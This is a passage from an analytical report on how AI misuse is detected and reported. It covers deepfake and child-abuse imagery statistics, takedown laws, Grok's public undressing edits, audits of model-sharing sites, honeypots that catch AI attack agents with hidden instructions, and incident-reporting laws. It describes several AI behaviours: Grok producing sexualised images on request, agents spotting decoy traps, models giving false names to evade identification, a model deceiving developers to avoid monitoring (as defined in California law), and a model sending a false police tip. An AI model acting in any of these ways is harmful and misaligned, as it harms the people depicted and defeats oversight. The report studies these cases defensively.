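| Victims' own reports in 2025 | 5,700 (all exploitation) | 397 (suspected fakes) |
| Reports as a share of victims | 0.45% | 0.17% |

The American share is too high, since most of the 5,700 reports probably had nothing to do with AI. Both shares could also be too low, because a teenager may have become a victim in any recent year, while the reports cover only 2025. If the victims' experiences were spread evenly over three years, the shares would triple to about 1.4% and 0.5%. The British figure is also based partly on an American survey result. Still, the share of victims who report to these two hotlines is probably around 1% or lower, far below the 34% who told a parent.

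Children's reports of suspected fakes are rising quickly. IWF's *Hundreds of British under-18s reporting nude or sexual imagery of themselves* (2026) gives 420 for the first half of 2026, more than in all of 2025. Part of the rise may come from publicity, and children have only been able to mark an image as fake since 2025. Analysts judged the images illegal in 56% of these reports in 2025 and 64% in the first half of 2026, so the growth does not seem to come from weaker cases. The analysts checked only whether the images were illegal. The children themselves judged whether they were fake, and the category includes images edited without AI.

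The IWF also counts images that its analysts find. It identified 6,310 AI-generated images of child abuse in the first half of 2026 and 4,512 in all of 2025 (Pandey, 2026, *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%*). An image count is a poor guide to the number of victims or offenders, because one person can generate thousands of pictures of the same child.

#### Matching images without sending them

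Image-matching services let victims act before an image spreads. NCMEC's Take It Down is for images of people taken before they turned 18. It turns an image into a short code, called a hash, which participating platforms can compare with the hashes of images on their own sites. Several social media companies use StopNCII, which offers hash matching against intimate-image abuse.

Take It Down received more than 130,000 submissions in 2025, covering over 273,000 images and videos. These numbers are much larger than the hotline figures, perhaps because users can stay anonymous. But people can use the service when they only fear that an image might be online, so a submission doesn't prove that one was posted. The published total also doesn't separate deepfakes from real photographs.

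A victim needs a copy of the image to create a hash, and someone who has only heard that a deepfake is going round their school may not have one. Matching can also fail to detect edited copies.

### Why 1.5 million AI reports do not mean 1.5 million cases of abuse

Companies send over 99% of reports to the CyberTipline. American law requires them to report any suspected child abuse imagery, online enticement and child sex trafficking that they become aware of on their services. Checking uploads against NCMEC's list of known images is voluntary, and 78 companies had access to the list at the end of 2025. The number of reports therefore depends heavily on how actively companies search. In 2025, just over 300 companies sent reports, and five of them sent more than three-quarters of the 21.3 million reports the CyberTipline received.

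A change in the law can also have a large effect on the number of reports. Congress extended platforms' reporting duty to child sex trafficking in 2024. Their reports of it rose from 8,480 in 2023 to 105,877 in 2025, and NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026) attributes the increase to the new duty.

Reports that mention generative AI have grown even faster. NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* gives 4,700 for 2023, 67,000 for 2024 and 1.5 million for 2025. It divides the 2025 reports as follows, with each number rounded down:

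| What the report was about | Reports |
|---|---|
| Amazon's submissions about AI training data | 1.1 million |
| Training data, other reports | 12,000 |
| Users generating or possessing AI-made abuse material | 7,000 |
| Users trying to generate it by uploading a file and writing a prompt | 30,000 |
| Users altering or otherwise using an abuse file with AI, without a written prompt | 145,000 |
| Other exploitation, such as grooming by chat | 3,000 |
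| Some link to AI, but too little information to say what | 133,000 |

Amazon had scanned the collections of files it uses to train AI models, including data from the public web. In Engadget's *Amazon discovered a 'high volume' of CSAM in its AI training data*, the company says it was looking for known abuse material to remove it, and that it knows of no case in which its models generated any. An image found in training data may show real abuse, but it is not evidence that anyone used AI to harm a child. Old images also keep turning up for years. NCMEC has received pictures of one child more than 1.4 million times over two decades.

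In 2024 Amazon and its subsidiaries sent 64,195 reports of all kinds. Fallon McNulty, who runs the CyberTipline, called the 2025 figure "an outlier" in The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material* (2026). She said those reports contained almost no information about where the material came from, so police could not use them to find an offender or a child.

#### How many reports involve material that users made

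NCMEC also publishes a total of more than 182,000 reports of offenders who possessed, generated or tried to generate AI-made abuse material. This appears to be the sum of three rows in the table (7,000 + 30,000 + 145,000). The largest row is the hardest to interpret, because a user who uploads an abuse image to an AI tool without a written prompt might be making a new image or only using the tool to handle an existing one.

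Only the 7,000 reports clearly involve finished AI-made material, and some of those users may have possessed it without making it. Between a few thousand and 182,000 reports therefore concern material that users made, plus an unknown share of the 133,000 unclear reports. Even 182,000 is only 12% of the 1.5 million.

The confusion begins with the form that companies fill in, which since October 2023 has had an option to mark a file as AI-generated. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society argues that a single tick box cannot show whether a report concerns old images in training data, new AI-made images, or a user's written request that produced nothing. It wants NCMEC to redesign the form.

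NCMEC received 485,000 AI-related reports in the first half of 2025, but nearly 80% of them involved no AI-made abuse material, according to Techdirt's *Six Months Of ‘AI CSAM Crisis’ Headlines Were Based On Misleading Data*. For months, news articles misread the total as evidence of a huge amount of AI-made imagery. Techdirt credits Bloomberg with uncovering Amazon's part in the misleading figure.

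Excluding Amazon's, there were about 400,000 reports in 2025, the figure in EconoTimes' *U.S. CyberTipline Logged More Than 400,000 AI-Linked Reports in 2025* (2026). That is still six times the 2024 total. Abuse with AI may well have increased, but more companies may also have started looking for it or ticking the box. The 2023 figure is an especially weak starting point because the tick box existed for only the last three months of that year.

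Companies also miss AI-made images in their own reports. Between 2023 and 2025, NCMEC staff labelled more than 158,000 reported images and videos as AI-generated, while the companies had marked just over 11,000. If NCMEC's labels are right and include every file the companies marked, the companies recognised about 7% of the AI-generated files NCMEC found. A company that doesn't notice an image is AI-made has no reason to ask which model produced it.

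Model developers, such as OpenAI, can also report to the CyberTipline. The developer then knows of the misuse before the authority does, whereas with fraud complaints the authority knows first. These reports are not always useful. In 2025, more than half of those from xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, and from Character Technologies, which makes Character.AI, did not show where the offence had taken place. NCMEC says that reports from xAI and Amazon improved in early 2026.

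Public incident databases contain far fewer cases. Jiao and colleagues found 1,331 incidents involving children in the three main databases, across all years and all kinds of harm. Only 47 of these came from the AI Incident Database.

### Two ways to report the same image

How quickly a platform removes a reported image can depend on which form the victim uses to report it. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested this on X, formerly Twitter, in *Reporting Non-Consensual Intimate Media*. They generated nude images of five fictional women, checked that the faces matched no real person, and posted each image ten times from ten new accounts.

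They then reported the 50 posts in the women's names. They reported 25 through X's form for non-consensual nudity and the other 25 as copyright violations under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a federal law that requires platforms to remove infringing material promptly.

| | Copyright form | Nudity form |
|---|---|---|
| Posts reported | 25 | 25 |
| Removed within 21 days | 25 | 0 |
| Time to removal | 13 to 25 hours, 20 on average | – |
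| Accounts suspended | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |

X removed all the copyright-reported posts of one woman within minutes of each other, so the 25 removals were not 25 independent decisions. But even with only five independent cases in each group, a five-to-none split would occur by chance only about once in 252 times, so the difference between the two reporting forms was almost certainly real.

Real victims may not fare as badly. X may have ignored some reports because its nudity form asks for official identification, which invented women do not have. The posts also had about eight views each, and X might act faster on an image that thousands of people have seen.

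Not every victim can use the copyright route. The researchers stated that the woman in the picture owned the copyright, but many deepfake victims could not truthfully say this, because copyright normally belongs to whoever took the photograph. X also passes the complainant's name and address to the person who posted the image, who may be the abuser.

All 50 images had been online for at least ten days before anyone reported them, and X had removed none of them. X allows nudity if everyone shown has agreed to it. Its software could not have detected from the images alone that these women had not agreed, so in cases like this X needs a report from the victim.

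Victims often find the reporting process distressing. Li, Kennon and colleagues interviewed 13 American adults about their experiences of reporting in 2025. Platforms made them look at the images again, offered categories that did not fit what had happened, and often rejected or ignored their reports. Many left the platforms. Thirteen interviews are too few to show how common these experiences are, but they show why someone might not report a second time.

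### The 48-hour rule

The Take It Down Act, which shares its name with NCMEC's service, became law in the United States in May 2025. It makes it a crime to publish intimate images, including AI-made ones, without consent. Since 19 May 2026 it has also required platforms to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request, and to make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies.

The duty applies to websites and apps that host material from their users, according to Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026). The FTC enforces it, with penalties of $53,088 per violation. The request must come from the person shown or someone acting for them. It must include a signature, enough information to find the image and a good-faith statement that the person did not consent.

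As with the deadlines for drug companies, the time limit starts only when the platform receives the request. If an abuser posts a deepfake on a Monday morning and the victim sends a request on Friday morning, the platform can comply by removing it on Sunday morning, six days after it was posted.

Most people who see a post do so early. Li, Zhang and colleagues cite research in which online content peaked within 30 hours. *Audit of takedown delays across social media reveals failure to reduce exposure* (Truong, Kim and colleagues, 2025) measured how long five large platforms took to remove illegal content under European rules, and simulated how such content spreads. In the simulations, removal within hours greatly reduced the number of people exposed, but the platforms' actual delays were too long to have this effect. A 48-hour limit may therefore do little to reduce early viewing, but it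 can still spare a victim months or years of having the image online.

As a rough comparison, NCMEC sent platforms more than 172,000 removal notices in 2025, and platforms took an average of 2.6 days to remove the images. That is longer than the new limit, even though the notices concerned children and came from an organisation that platforms know well. The average presumably leaves out images that platforms never removed.

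#### What has happened since May 2026

Nearly all large platforms had a way to report sexual deepfakes by the legal deadline. Indicator's *Tech platforms are now required by US law to remove deepfake nudes* checked 16 apps and platforms between 12 and 19 May and found one on all but Apple's App Store. Some forms were hard to find, and Bluesky accepted reports only from people with an account. Indicator did not test whether the platforms removed what was reported.

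Newsroom America reports that the FTC sent warning letters to a dozen websites on 20 May. The FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) explains how victims can file a complaint with the agency if their images are still online after 48 hours. NCOSE, a campaign group that supported the TAKE IT DOWN Act, reports in *Progress! Enforcement of the TAKE IT DOWN Act Gathers Momentum* (2026) that the authorities have seized web domains under the law for the first time.

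None of this shows how often platforms meet the deadline. Techdirt's *Hey Platforms* called on companies to include removal requests in their transparency reports from the day the rule took effect. Those reports could give the number of requests, the share that led to removal and how long removal took. They should also count mistaken removals, because a company that fears a fine may take down lawful images without checking. Repeating the experiment on X would be another good test, because a federal law now backs X's nudity form too.

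An earlier study, *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (February 2026), gives some reason for doubt. It looked at forums where people share sexual deepfakes, after Congress had passed the Act and a major deepfake site had closed, and found that the sharing mostly moved elsewhere instead of declining. But the study came out before the 48-hour rule applied, and the people who run such forums are less likely to comply with the rule than a large company is.

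The Act also leaves most of the work to victims. According to Qiwei Li, the lead researcher on the X experiment, they must search for the images, document them, send the requests, and start again when a copy appears on another site (Hindi, 2026, *What does it take to get non-consensual nudity removed online*).

### Grok's public images

In the best-known case so far, the developer could see the misuse as it happened. Grok is built into X, and at the end of December 2025 users were asking it to edit photographs of real people to show them in bikinis or otherwise undressed. Grok complied and posted the results publicly. Harvard University's Applied Social Media Lab (2026) blames the decision to build such a tool into X for the large-scale creation and spread of intimate images.

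Techdirt describes what happened next:

- **Around the new year:** Elon Musk, who owns X and xAI, joined in. He asked Grok to put his own head on a picture of a man in a bikini, and replied "perfect" to the result.
- **Early January 2026:** Journalists increasingly pointed out that users were doing this to pictures of children, and that some results might be illegal. Musk then announced that people who used Grok in this way would "suffer consequences".
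- **The following months:** Police arrested several people for making child abuse imagery with Grok, in some cases because X had reported them to NCMEC. A number of people sued xAI over the images.
- **July 2026:** xAI, in turn, sued one of Grok's users. It also went to court to block a new law in Minnesota that bans nudification technology.

Because Grok's replies were public, outsiders could estimate the scale of the misuse without access to xAI's logs. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Grok posts 200,000 images in a week, and a researcher draws a random sample of 2,000 and finds that 300 (15%) are sexualised pictures of real people. The total for the week would be about 30,000. The estimate would miss posts that users had deleted and anything made in private, and it would count images rather than victims. Outsiders could not make this kind of estimate for a nudify app that sends each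 picture only to the user's phone.

The detection lag must have been very short, since Musk was commenting on the trend while it was happening. He may not have known then that some of the pictures showed children, but his company could have checked. According to Techdirt, he issued his warning only after media coverage grew. xAI would have learned little from faster victim reports that it could not already see.

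### Why removal requests rarely reach the developer

Grok is also unusual because Musk's companies control both the model and the platform. If a victim asks X to remove an image that Grok made, the request goes to a business that can also change the model. Usually, different companies control the model and the platform. The victim can tell the platform where the image is and who is in it, but seldom knows which program made it. The Take It Down Act doesn't require the platform to find out or to inform the developer.

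Tools for making sexual deepfakes are easy to find. The Applied Social Media Lab cites a 2025 study in which researchers searched Google, Yahoo and Bing for terms such as "nudify" and "undress app". Every search led to at least one working tool within the first 20 results. A platform that wanted to notify the developer whose tool made an image would have many possible developers to consider.

Hashes could help trace a deepfake to the account used to make it, without anyone having to share the image. If developers kept the hash of every picture their image generators produced, a platform could send them the hash of each deepfake it removed, and a developer that found a match could look up the account. The match would fail if the user had edited the picture enough or had made it with an open-weight model on a private computer.

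## Looking for misuse of open-weight models

The developer of an open-weight model sees no requests, has no accounts to close, and can't recall downloaded copies. It can publish a safer version, but nobody has to switch. *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (Johnson, 2026) quotes an analyst at the security company CrowdStrike who says that many attackers do well enough with older models, whose safeguards are easy to overcome.

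Suppose the fraudster who called Ingrid on 3 March had downloaded an open-weight voice model in January. The developer might have counted one more download that month, and would have seen nothing after that. It would learn of the fraud only if somebody else identified the model and reported it to the developer. If nobody does, the detection lag starts on 3 March and never ends. A developer that hears of 10 frauds out of 100, each after a week, records an average lag of one week, but all 100 have no median lag because more than half are never detected.

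Some use of open-weight models does leave logs. Many companies run these models on their own servers and sell access, and they can monitor their customers much as OpenAI does. The logs belong to the hosting company, and the model's developer still doesn't see how the model is used.

The law firm Mishcon de Reya points out that capable attackers may choose open models to avoid monitoring. If so, better monitoring of hosted models could reduce the number of cases that developers see without reducing misuse.

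Outsiders therefore have to look for traces of misuse elsewhere. We can judge each of their methods by whether it provides what Sentinel gets from insurers: a defined population, a record of exposure and a record of harm.

### Audits of model-sharing sites

People who adapt an image model for a particular purpose often share the result, called a variant, on a public website. Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) studied two such sites, Civitai and Hugging Face, in *Deepfakes on Demand*. On Civitai, they collected every variant its creator had tagged "Celebrity" and found that nearly all were meant to produce realistic pictures of a real person. Users uploaded 34,439 of them between November 2022, when the site opened, and December 2024. Other users downloaded them 14.9 million times.

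The tag is imprecise. More than 1,000 of the variants also carried an Instagram tag, and one depicted a person with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

Hawkins and colleagues also read the names and descriptions of 15,349 variants of two popular model families, Stable Diffusion and Flux. About 2,080 were for deepfakes, and 96% of those depicted women. Civitai hosted about 1,880 of the deepfake variants and Hugging Face about 200.

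The audit's evidence is weakest on harm, because the researchers generated no images, for ethical reasons, and had to judge each variant's purpose from its labels. Of the "Celebrity" variants, 14.5% had the tag "sexy", but fewer than 0.4% had the tags "nude" or "nsfw". Civitai bans sexual images of real people, so uploaders have good reason to avoid explicit tags. The share of variants that people used for sexual images could therefore be far higher than either number.

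The variants had been online for five months to two and a half years when the study appeared in May 2025. An audit could be much faster, because both sites let software read their listings. Monthly uploads to Civitai jumped in August 2024, the month Flux came out, and reached almost 2,400 that December. Anyone repeating the count monthly would have noticed the jump within weeks.

An audit misses variants that people share privately, but it can identify people who don't know about the images, whom a survey of victims would leave out. A variant usually carries the name of the person it depicts, so an auditor could warn that person, perhaps before anyone had circulated a picture.

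### Whether downloads can serve as exposure

Downloads are the obvious measure of exposure for an open-weight model, but they are a poor one.

Download counts on the two sites aren't directly comparable, because Hugging Face shows a variant's downloads over the past month and Civitai shows them over its lifetime. In the Stable Diffusion and Flux sample, deepfake variants had about 78,000 monthly downloads on Hugging Face and 1.48 million lifetime downloads on Civitai, or 19 times as many. If the Hugging Face figure had held for a year, the total there would have been about 935,000, and Civitai's total would have been 1.6 times as large.

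Downloads also don't show how many people used a variant or what they made with it. One person may download 50 variants, and one copy may reach hundreds of people through a chat group. To use invented numbers, if people used one in ten of the 14.9 million downloads and made 20 images with each, they would have made about 30 million images. If they used half and made 500 images with each, the total would be about 3.7 billion. Hawkins and colleagues think statistics on the sexual images themselves are unlikely to become available, because people make them on their own computers.

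Abraham and colleagues had the same problem when they tried to turn deepfake incidents into a rate. They counted GitHub stars, a kind of public bookmark, on eight popular deepfake projects, and halved the weight of each star every 24 months to allow for people losing interest. So 10,000 stars from January 2024 count as 5,000 in January 2026. But people can star a project without installing it, and most people who install a program probably never star it. If a project gains stars from programmers who only want to look at it, the calculated risk per user falls even though the actual risk hasn't. Abraham and colleagues call such measures imperfect.

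Download counts are more useful for comparing variants on the same site over the same period, and a site can use them to decide which files to look at first. The 100 most popular "Celebrity" variants, 0.3% of the total, accounted for 1.4 million downloads, or nearly 10%.

### Counts on hidden forums

The Internet Watch Foundation looks for the images themselves. In 2023 its analysts found 20,254 AI-generated images on a single dark web forum in one month, according to The Decoder's *Experts report alarming rise in AI-generated child pornography content*. They selected 11,108 that might be criminal, and 12 analysts spent a total of 87.5 hours assessing these, or about 28 seconds per image. They judged 2,978 (27%) illegal under one of two British laws.

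This comes closer to active surveillance than most AI misuse data, because it covers a defined place and period and a trained person decides what counts. If analysts repeated it on the same forum with the same rules, they could measure a trend. But it has no measure of exposure, since nobody knows how many members were making images. The forum also may not resemble others.

Waiting for reports gives very different figures. IWF's *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%* (2026) records 491 reports containing realistic AI-made abuse material in 2025, up from 193 in 2024. One report can cover many images, so counts of reports can't be compared directly with counts of images. But people who trade such images on a hidden forum are unlikely to report one another, however many images they make.

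IWF's *Harm without limits* (2026) describes another forum, which offered 202 custom models when analysts examined it in December 2025. Some of the models produced likenesses of known abuse victims or child actors. These files are small and run offline, so hosting sites can't track them after they are downloaded. The count shows that the models were available that month, but not how long people had been using them.

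Analysts fail to recognise some images as AI-made even when they examine them. According to the IWF, its experts can often tell that an image is synthetic only because they know the child and know the event never happened. If they don't know the child, they may record the image as a photograph.

The IWF's yearly totals also mix images from open-weight models with images from hosted services and "nudify" apps. In 2025, it assessed 8,029 AI-generated images and videos as realistic child abuse. Of these, 3,443 were videos, up from 13 the year before. An increase that large is hard to explain by more thorough searching alone, but the totals don't show how much of it came from open-weight models.

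### Decoy servers

A decoy server, or honeypot, looks like a badly protected computer but has no real users, so almost anyone who tries to break in is an attacker. *LLM Agent Honeypot* (Reworr, 2024) describes one used to look for attacks by AI agents, meaning language models that choose and carry out the steps of an attack themselves. In about three months, the honeypot recorded 8,130,731 attempts. Eight of them, or about one in a million, seemed to come from AI agents.

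The project's dashboard, Palisade Research's *LLM Agent Honeypot*, later showed 16,629,593 attempts and 14 possible agents, three of which also passed a second test based on timing. That is six more possible agents in a further 8.5 million attempts, too few to show whether the share had changed.

The one-in-a-million figure is a share of attempts rather than of attackers, so it is less reassuring than it sounds. Simple automated programs try the same few passwords on millions of machines. An AI agent may make far fewer attempts and do more damage with each.

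The test may also miss newer agents. It relied on hidden instructions that a language model would follow and a simple program would not. In *Say Shibboleth*, Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026) tried hidden instructions on recent models, and all of the models recognised them as attempted manipulation. Most still responded, but in 12 of 21 runs the agent went on to describe the server as a trap, which gives an attacker a chance to leave.

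Decoys record attacks as they happen, so the detection lag for their operators is close to zero. In *Proof Over Prediction*, Zenity, which sells protection for AI systems, describes nearly 10,000 attempts on decoys that imitated AI infrastructure. Attackers were exploiting a serious flaw in one widely used program within five days of the flaw's publication.

Decoys can't show how much harm attacks do, because they hold nothing of value. They also can't show how many attackers there are, because nobody knows what share of them will come across a particular decoy. An attacker who picks out a victim by name probably never will. In a case Johnson describes, the attacker chose a healthcare organisation in Argentina and left the rest to an AI agent, which got in within 90 minutes.

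### Malware collections and open servers

Security companies keep large collections of malicious programs that customers, victims and researchers send in. Analysts can search these collections for programs that call a language model while they run. The code may name the model, so it is one of the few kinds of evidence that can connect an attack to a particular open-weight model.

The sample contains only programs that somebody caught and submitted. It leaves out programs that were written with a model but don't call one, which is probably a much more common use of AI. The submission date shows only that a program existed by then, so the misuse may have begun much earlier. Analysts quoted by Johnson say that hackers increasingly build new software for each target. This makes it harder to sort programs into families and to see that two attacks are related.

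Researchers can also scan the internet for servers that let anyone send requests to a model. A scan counts these servers on one day and sometimes identifies the models, but it doesn't show who uses them or why. Most of the owners are probably careless rather than malicious. Zenity found that attackers take over exposed AI servers and use them to run agents against other targets without the owner's knowledge. The owner may then have the only log of the attacker's requests, and has no reason to read it.

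| Method | Population | Exposure | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit of a model-sharing site | All public variants on the site | Downloads, loosely | Apparent purpose of the variant |
| Count on a hidden forum | One forum in one month | None | Illegal images |
| Decoy servers | Unknown share of attackers | None | Attempts that do no damage |
| Malware collections | Programs that somebody sent in | None | A malicious program, without its victims |
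| Scans for open servers | Servers reachable that day | Number of servers, not their use | None |

Combining the methods doesn't fill the gaps, because no shared number connects a download on Civitai with an image on a forum.

### The British warning of November 2026

On 24 November 2026 the UK government's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. In *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026), three NCSC officials attribute the rise to software originally written to test an organisation's defences, which attackers combine with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". Such resellers offer unauthorised access to hosted models.

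Unlike requests to a downloaded model, requests through a reseller still reach the developer's servers, even if they are mixed with other customers' requests under the reseller's account. The NCSC's phrase covers both kinds of access, so it does not show how much of the rise involved open models.

The statement rests on incidents that organisations in several sectors reported. An incident handler and a data scientist helped write it, so they were presumably close to the evidence. But neither Johnson nor Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, says how many incidents there were or names a model. Martin does name the attack software that the agency sees most often, Artex. Knowing the software isn't enough to identify the model, since attackers can evidently combine the same software with different models.

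According to the NCSC, these attacks are "noisy" and easy to detect, so victims probably notice and report them more readily than quieter attacks. If attackers switched from quiet manual methods to noisy automated ones, reports would rise even if the number of attacks stayed the same.

Three weeks earlier, the agency had seemed less sure. Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, reported on 3 November that experts had not yet seen a rise in exploitation to match the surge in newly discovered software flaws. Late reports may explain the change, because the agency may not have heard about some incidents from September and October until November. The two statements may also refer to different things, since AI-assisted attacks can increase while the total number of attacks hardly changes. Either way, the earliest attacks in the count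 were at most 12 weeks old when the public heard about them, a shorter delay than most in AI incident databases.

Other evidence provides weak support. Kobie (2026), in *Security companies are turning away would-be clients because they lack the capacity*, describes a Reuters survey of 16 security companies, which reported 30% to 100% more breaches and blamed AI. These companies profit from alarm about attacks, and a victim that one company turns away may contact several others and be counted more than once.

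The NCSC had nevertheless expected a change in this direction. In an earlier assessment of the threat up to 2027, it judged that capable open models probably made it easier to build attack tools. The later statement is good evidence that attacks with AI have increased in Britain, but much weaker evidence about the part open-weight models played.

### How often an output can be traced to a model

There appears to be no published figure for how often investigators can identify the model behind a real harm.

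Images sometimes carry hidden information about the model, software and any variants used to produce them, though the IWF warns that users can often remove it completely. The IWF could estimate how often files can be traced to a model by recording whether each one it handles contains a model's name. If 800 of last year's 8,029 images and videos did, the rate would be about 10%.

Even a successful trace may lead to more than one party. For example, an image might come from a variant of Stability AI's Stable Diffusion that an anonymous user trained to generate one woman's face. Stability AI could use the finding when designing its next model, but it couldn't stop anyone from using the variant.

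Investigators of cyberattacks have sometimes identified the model used by luck. Pasquini and colleagues cite a campaign in which a team at the security company Palo Alto Networks identified the Chinese model DeepSeek because the attacker had accidentally left session logs exposed. A victim who sees only the attack has much less evidence of which model was used.

Pasquini and colleagues therefore built decoys that identify the model from what an attacking agent declares and writes. They tested the decoys on 15 open and closed models. Two of them identified the model correctly in 90% to 92% of attacks, and a third did so in 84%. Across the three decoys, accuracy by model ranged from 79% for Hy3 to 100% for Grok-4.6.

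The researchers also told six models to give a false name. Accuracy on one decoy then fell to 8%, because the method accepted any plausible name. When they changed it to accept only the names of models whose writing it could already recognize, accuracy recovered to 79%.

Real attacks will be harder to trace than these, partly because some models are much more common than others. Suppose a rare model carries out 2% of attacks, and the decoy correctly identifies it 90% of the time but also wrongly names it in 1% of the other attacks (these rates are invented). Out of 10,000 attacks, the decoy would name the model correctly 180 times and wrongly 98 times, so about a third of the accusations against the model's developer would be wrong.

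A small trial on the open internet has recorded real attackers. In one case the decoy identified the attacker's model as DeepSeek-V4.1, which was not among the 15 models. The researchers say such findings are sparse, and they want to run a larger network of decoys to track which models attackers use.

### Proposals for seeing more

Model-sharing sites are the last place where anyone can count the copies of an open-weight model. Hawkins and colleagues want these sites to require evidence that a depicted person has consented, and to ban users who repeatedly break the rules. A few bans could have a large effect, since one of the 2,804 people who uploaded "Celebrity" variants uploaded 975 of them.

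Hugging Face prohibits publishing content without the consent of the person depicted, but seems to act mainly on complaints. At the time of the study, Civitai prohibited suggestive pictures of real people but did not clearly prohibit models that could produce them, so someone uploading such a model could comply by choosing a harmless example picture.

Civitai told Thorn, whose safety principles it had adopted, that it had blocked 400 attempts to upload models designed to generate child abuse imagery and was removing about five to ten models a month. Requiring sites to report such numbers could make them regular and comparable. The most useful addition would be the number of downloads before removal, because those copies remain in use. Removing a variant after two days and 30 downloads achieves much more than removing it after a year and 10,000 downloads.

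*Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) argues that responsibility for reporting incidents with open-weight models should extend to everyone involved in deploying them, because developers can't observe these incidents. That could include the company that sells access to a model and the business that builds it into an app. The paper also calls for less burdensome ways to report and for common standards, without which the reports would be unreliable.

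Privacy is the main objection to sites reporting more than download totals, which name nobody. The basic version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 had more than 3 million downloads a month on Hugging Face. If one in 10,000 was for abuse, a list of everyone who downloaded it would name about 300 offenders and nearly 3 million other people. Handing over names is easier to justify when the file is illegal. When the IWF published its 2026 report, the British Parliament was close to making it a crime to make, possess or supply a model for producing child abuse imagery.

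A duty on public sites would also do nothing about hidden forums, and it might drive more people to them. When a large deepfake site closed, its users mostly carried on elsewhere. If the same happened with variants, the count on Civitai would fall and a regulator might mistake the drop for success.

Content marking would help identify AI-generated images after they leave the user's computer. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of systems that generate synthetic media to make the output identifiable, for example with a watermark or hidden information in the file. Someone who runs the model privately may be able to leave the mark out because they control the software. Marked images would therefore come disproportionately from careless users and developers who follow the rules.

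How much a mark reduces privacy depends on what it contains. A mark that identified the user's account or device could expose someone who publishes lawful satire anonymously. The IWF would need only the model's name to count how many of its images came from each developer's model.

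## Laws that require developers to report

A developer that discovers a serious harm may be legally required to report it to the authorities. The European Union and California have such laws in force, and New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois has also enacted one, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). These laws cover only severe harms, and they mostly regulate what happens after a developer discovers one.

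### Who has to report what

The EU's AI Act contains two reporting duties. Article 55 applies to companies that provide general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones. Article 73 applies to high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Mengesha and colleagues point out that reports under Article 55 go to the EU's AI Office and those under Article 73 go to national authorities, and that nobody has to combine or publish them.

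Under the Act as adopted in 2024, a serious incident is one that leads to any of the following:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

Article 55 requires a report "without undue delay". The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary guide that OpenAI and several other large developers have signed, sets deadlines of 2 to 15 days for these reports, depending on the harm.

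California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, applies to frontier developers. These are companies that have trained a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations, or have started to. They must report four kinds of "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to the model's parameters, and this results in death or injury.
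- A "catastrophic risk" materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of the model, and this causes death or injury.
- The model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* covers the same four kinds of incident but sets a much shorter deadline. The governor signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The reporting rules are in the Senate's *Section 1422* (2026).

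| | EU, Article 55 | EU, Article 73 | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Providers of models with systemic risk | Providers and deployers of high-risk systems | Frontier developers | Frontier developers |
| To whom | AI Office | National authorities | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Which harms | Serious incidents | Serious incidents | Critical safety incidents | Critical safety incidents |
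| What starts the clock | Awareness that the model was involved (Code of Practice) | Awareness of the incident | Discovery of the incident | Determining that an incident occurred, or having facts that support a reasonable belief |
| Deadline | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for serious cybersecurity breaches, 10 for deaths, 15 for other harms (Code of Practice) | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 10 for deaths, 15 for most other harms | 15 days | 72 hours |
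| If someone is in imminent danger | No separate deadline | No separate deadline | 24 hours, to a suitable authority | 24 hours, to a suitable authority |
| What the public sees | No duty to publish | No duty to publish | Reports exempt from public records law; anonymised yearly summary | Reports exempt from public records law; anonymised yearly summary |

Article 55 has applied since August 2025, but the European Commission could not impose fines under it until August 2026. The rules for high-risk systems were originally due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them by up to 16 months.

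California has not published a count of the reports it has received. Section 22757.13 of the state's Business and Professions Code requires the first yearly summary by 1 January 2027, and New York's first is due a year later. Both summaries go to state politicians.

### What a deadline can shorten

All these deadlines start when the developer becomes aware of the harm or has good reason to suspect it. The time from the start of a harm until an authority hears of it from the developer has two parts:

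time to the authority = developer's detection lag + time the developer takes to report.

A deadline limits only the time between the developer learning of misuse and reporting it. Suppose the laws covered the fraud against Ingrid on 3 March, and the voice model's developer first heard of it from a journalist on 10 June. A 15-day deadline would require a report by 25 June, 114 days after the fraud, and New York's 72-hour deadline would require one by 13 June, after 102 days. If the developer had instead found the fraudster's account in its logs on 4 March, the report would have been due by 19 March, after 16 days, even under the 15-day deadline.

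A recent case shows the same pattern, although it involved a model acting on its own rather than misuse. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes how an Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic noticed in late September and told the police in early October. The police criticised the delay of about two months. A 72-hour deadline would probably have shortened it by at most about a week.

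A deadline that starts with discovery also gives a developer a reason not to look hard for incidents, because it doesn't have to report what it never finds. Under New York's rule, a developer can't put off the deadline by delaying its formal conclusion, since the 72 hours also start once it has enough facts for a reasonable belief that an incident occurred. But the rule doesn't require it to look for those facts.

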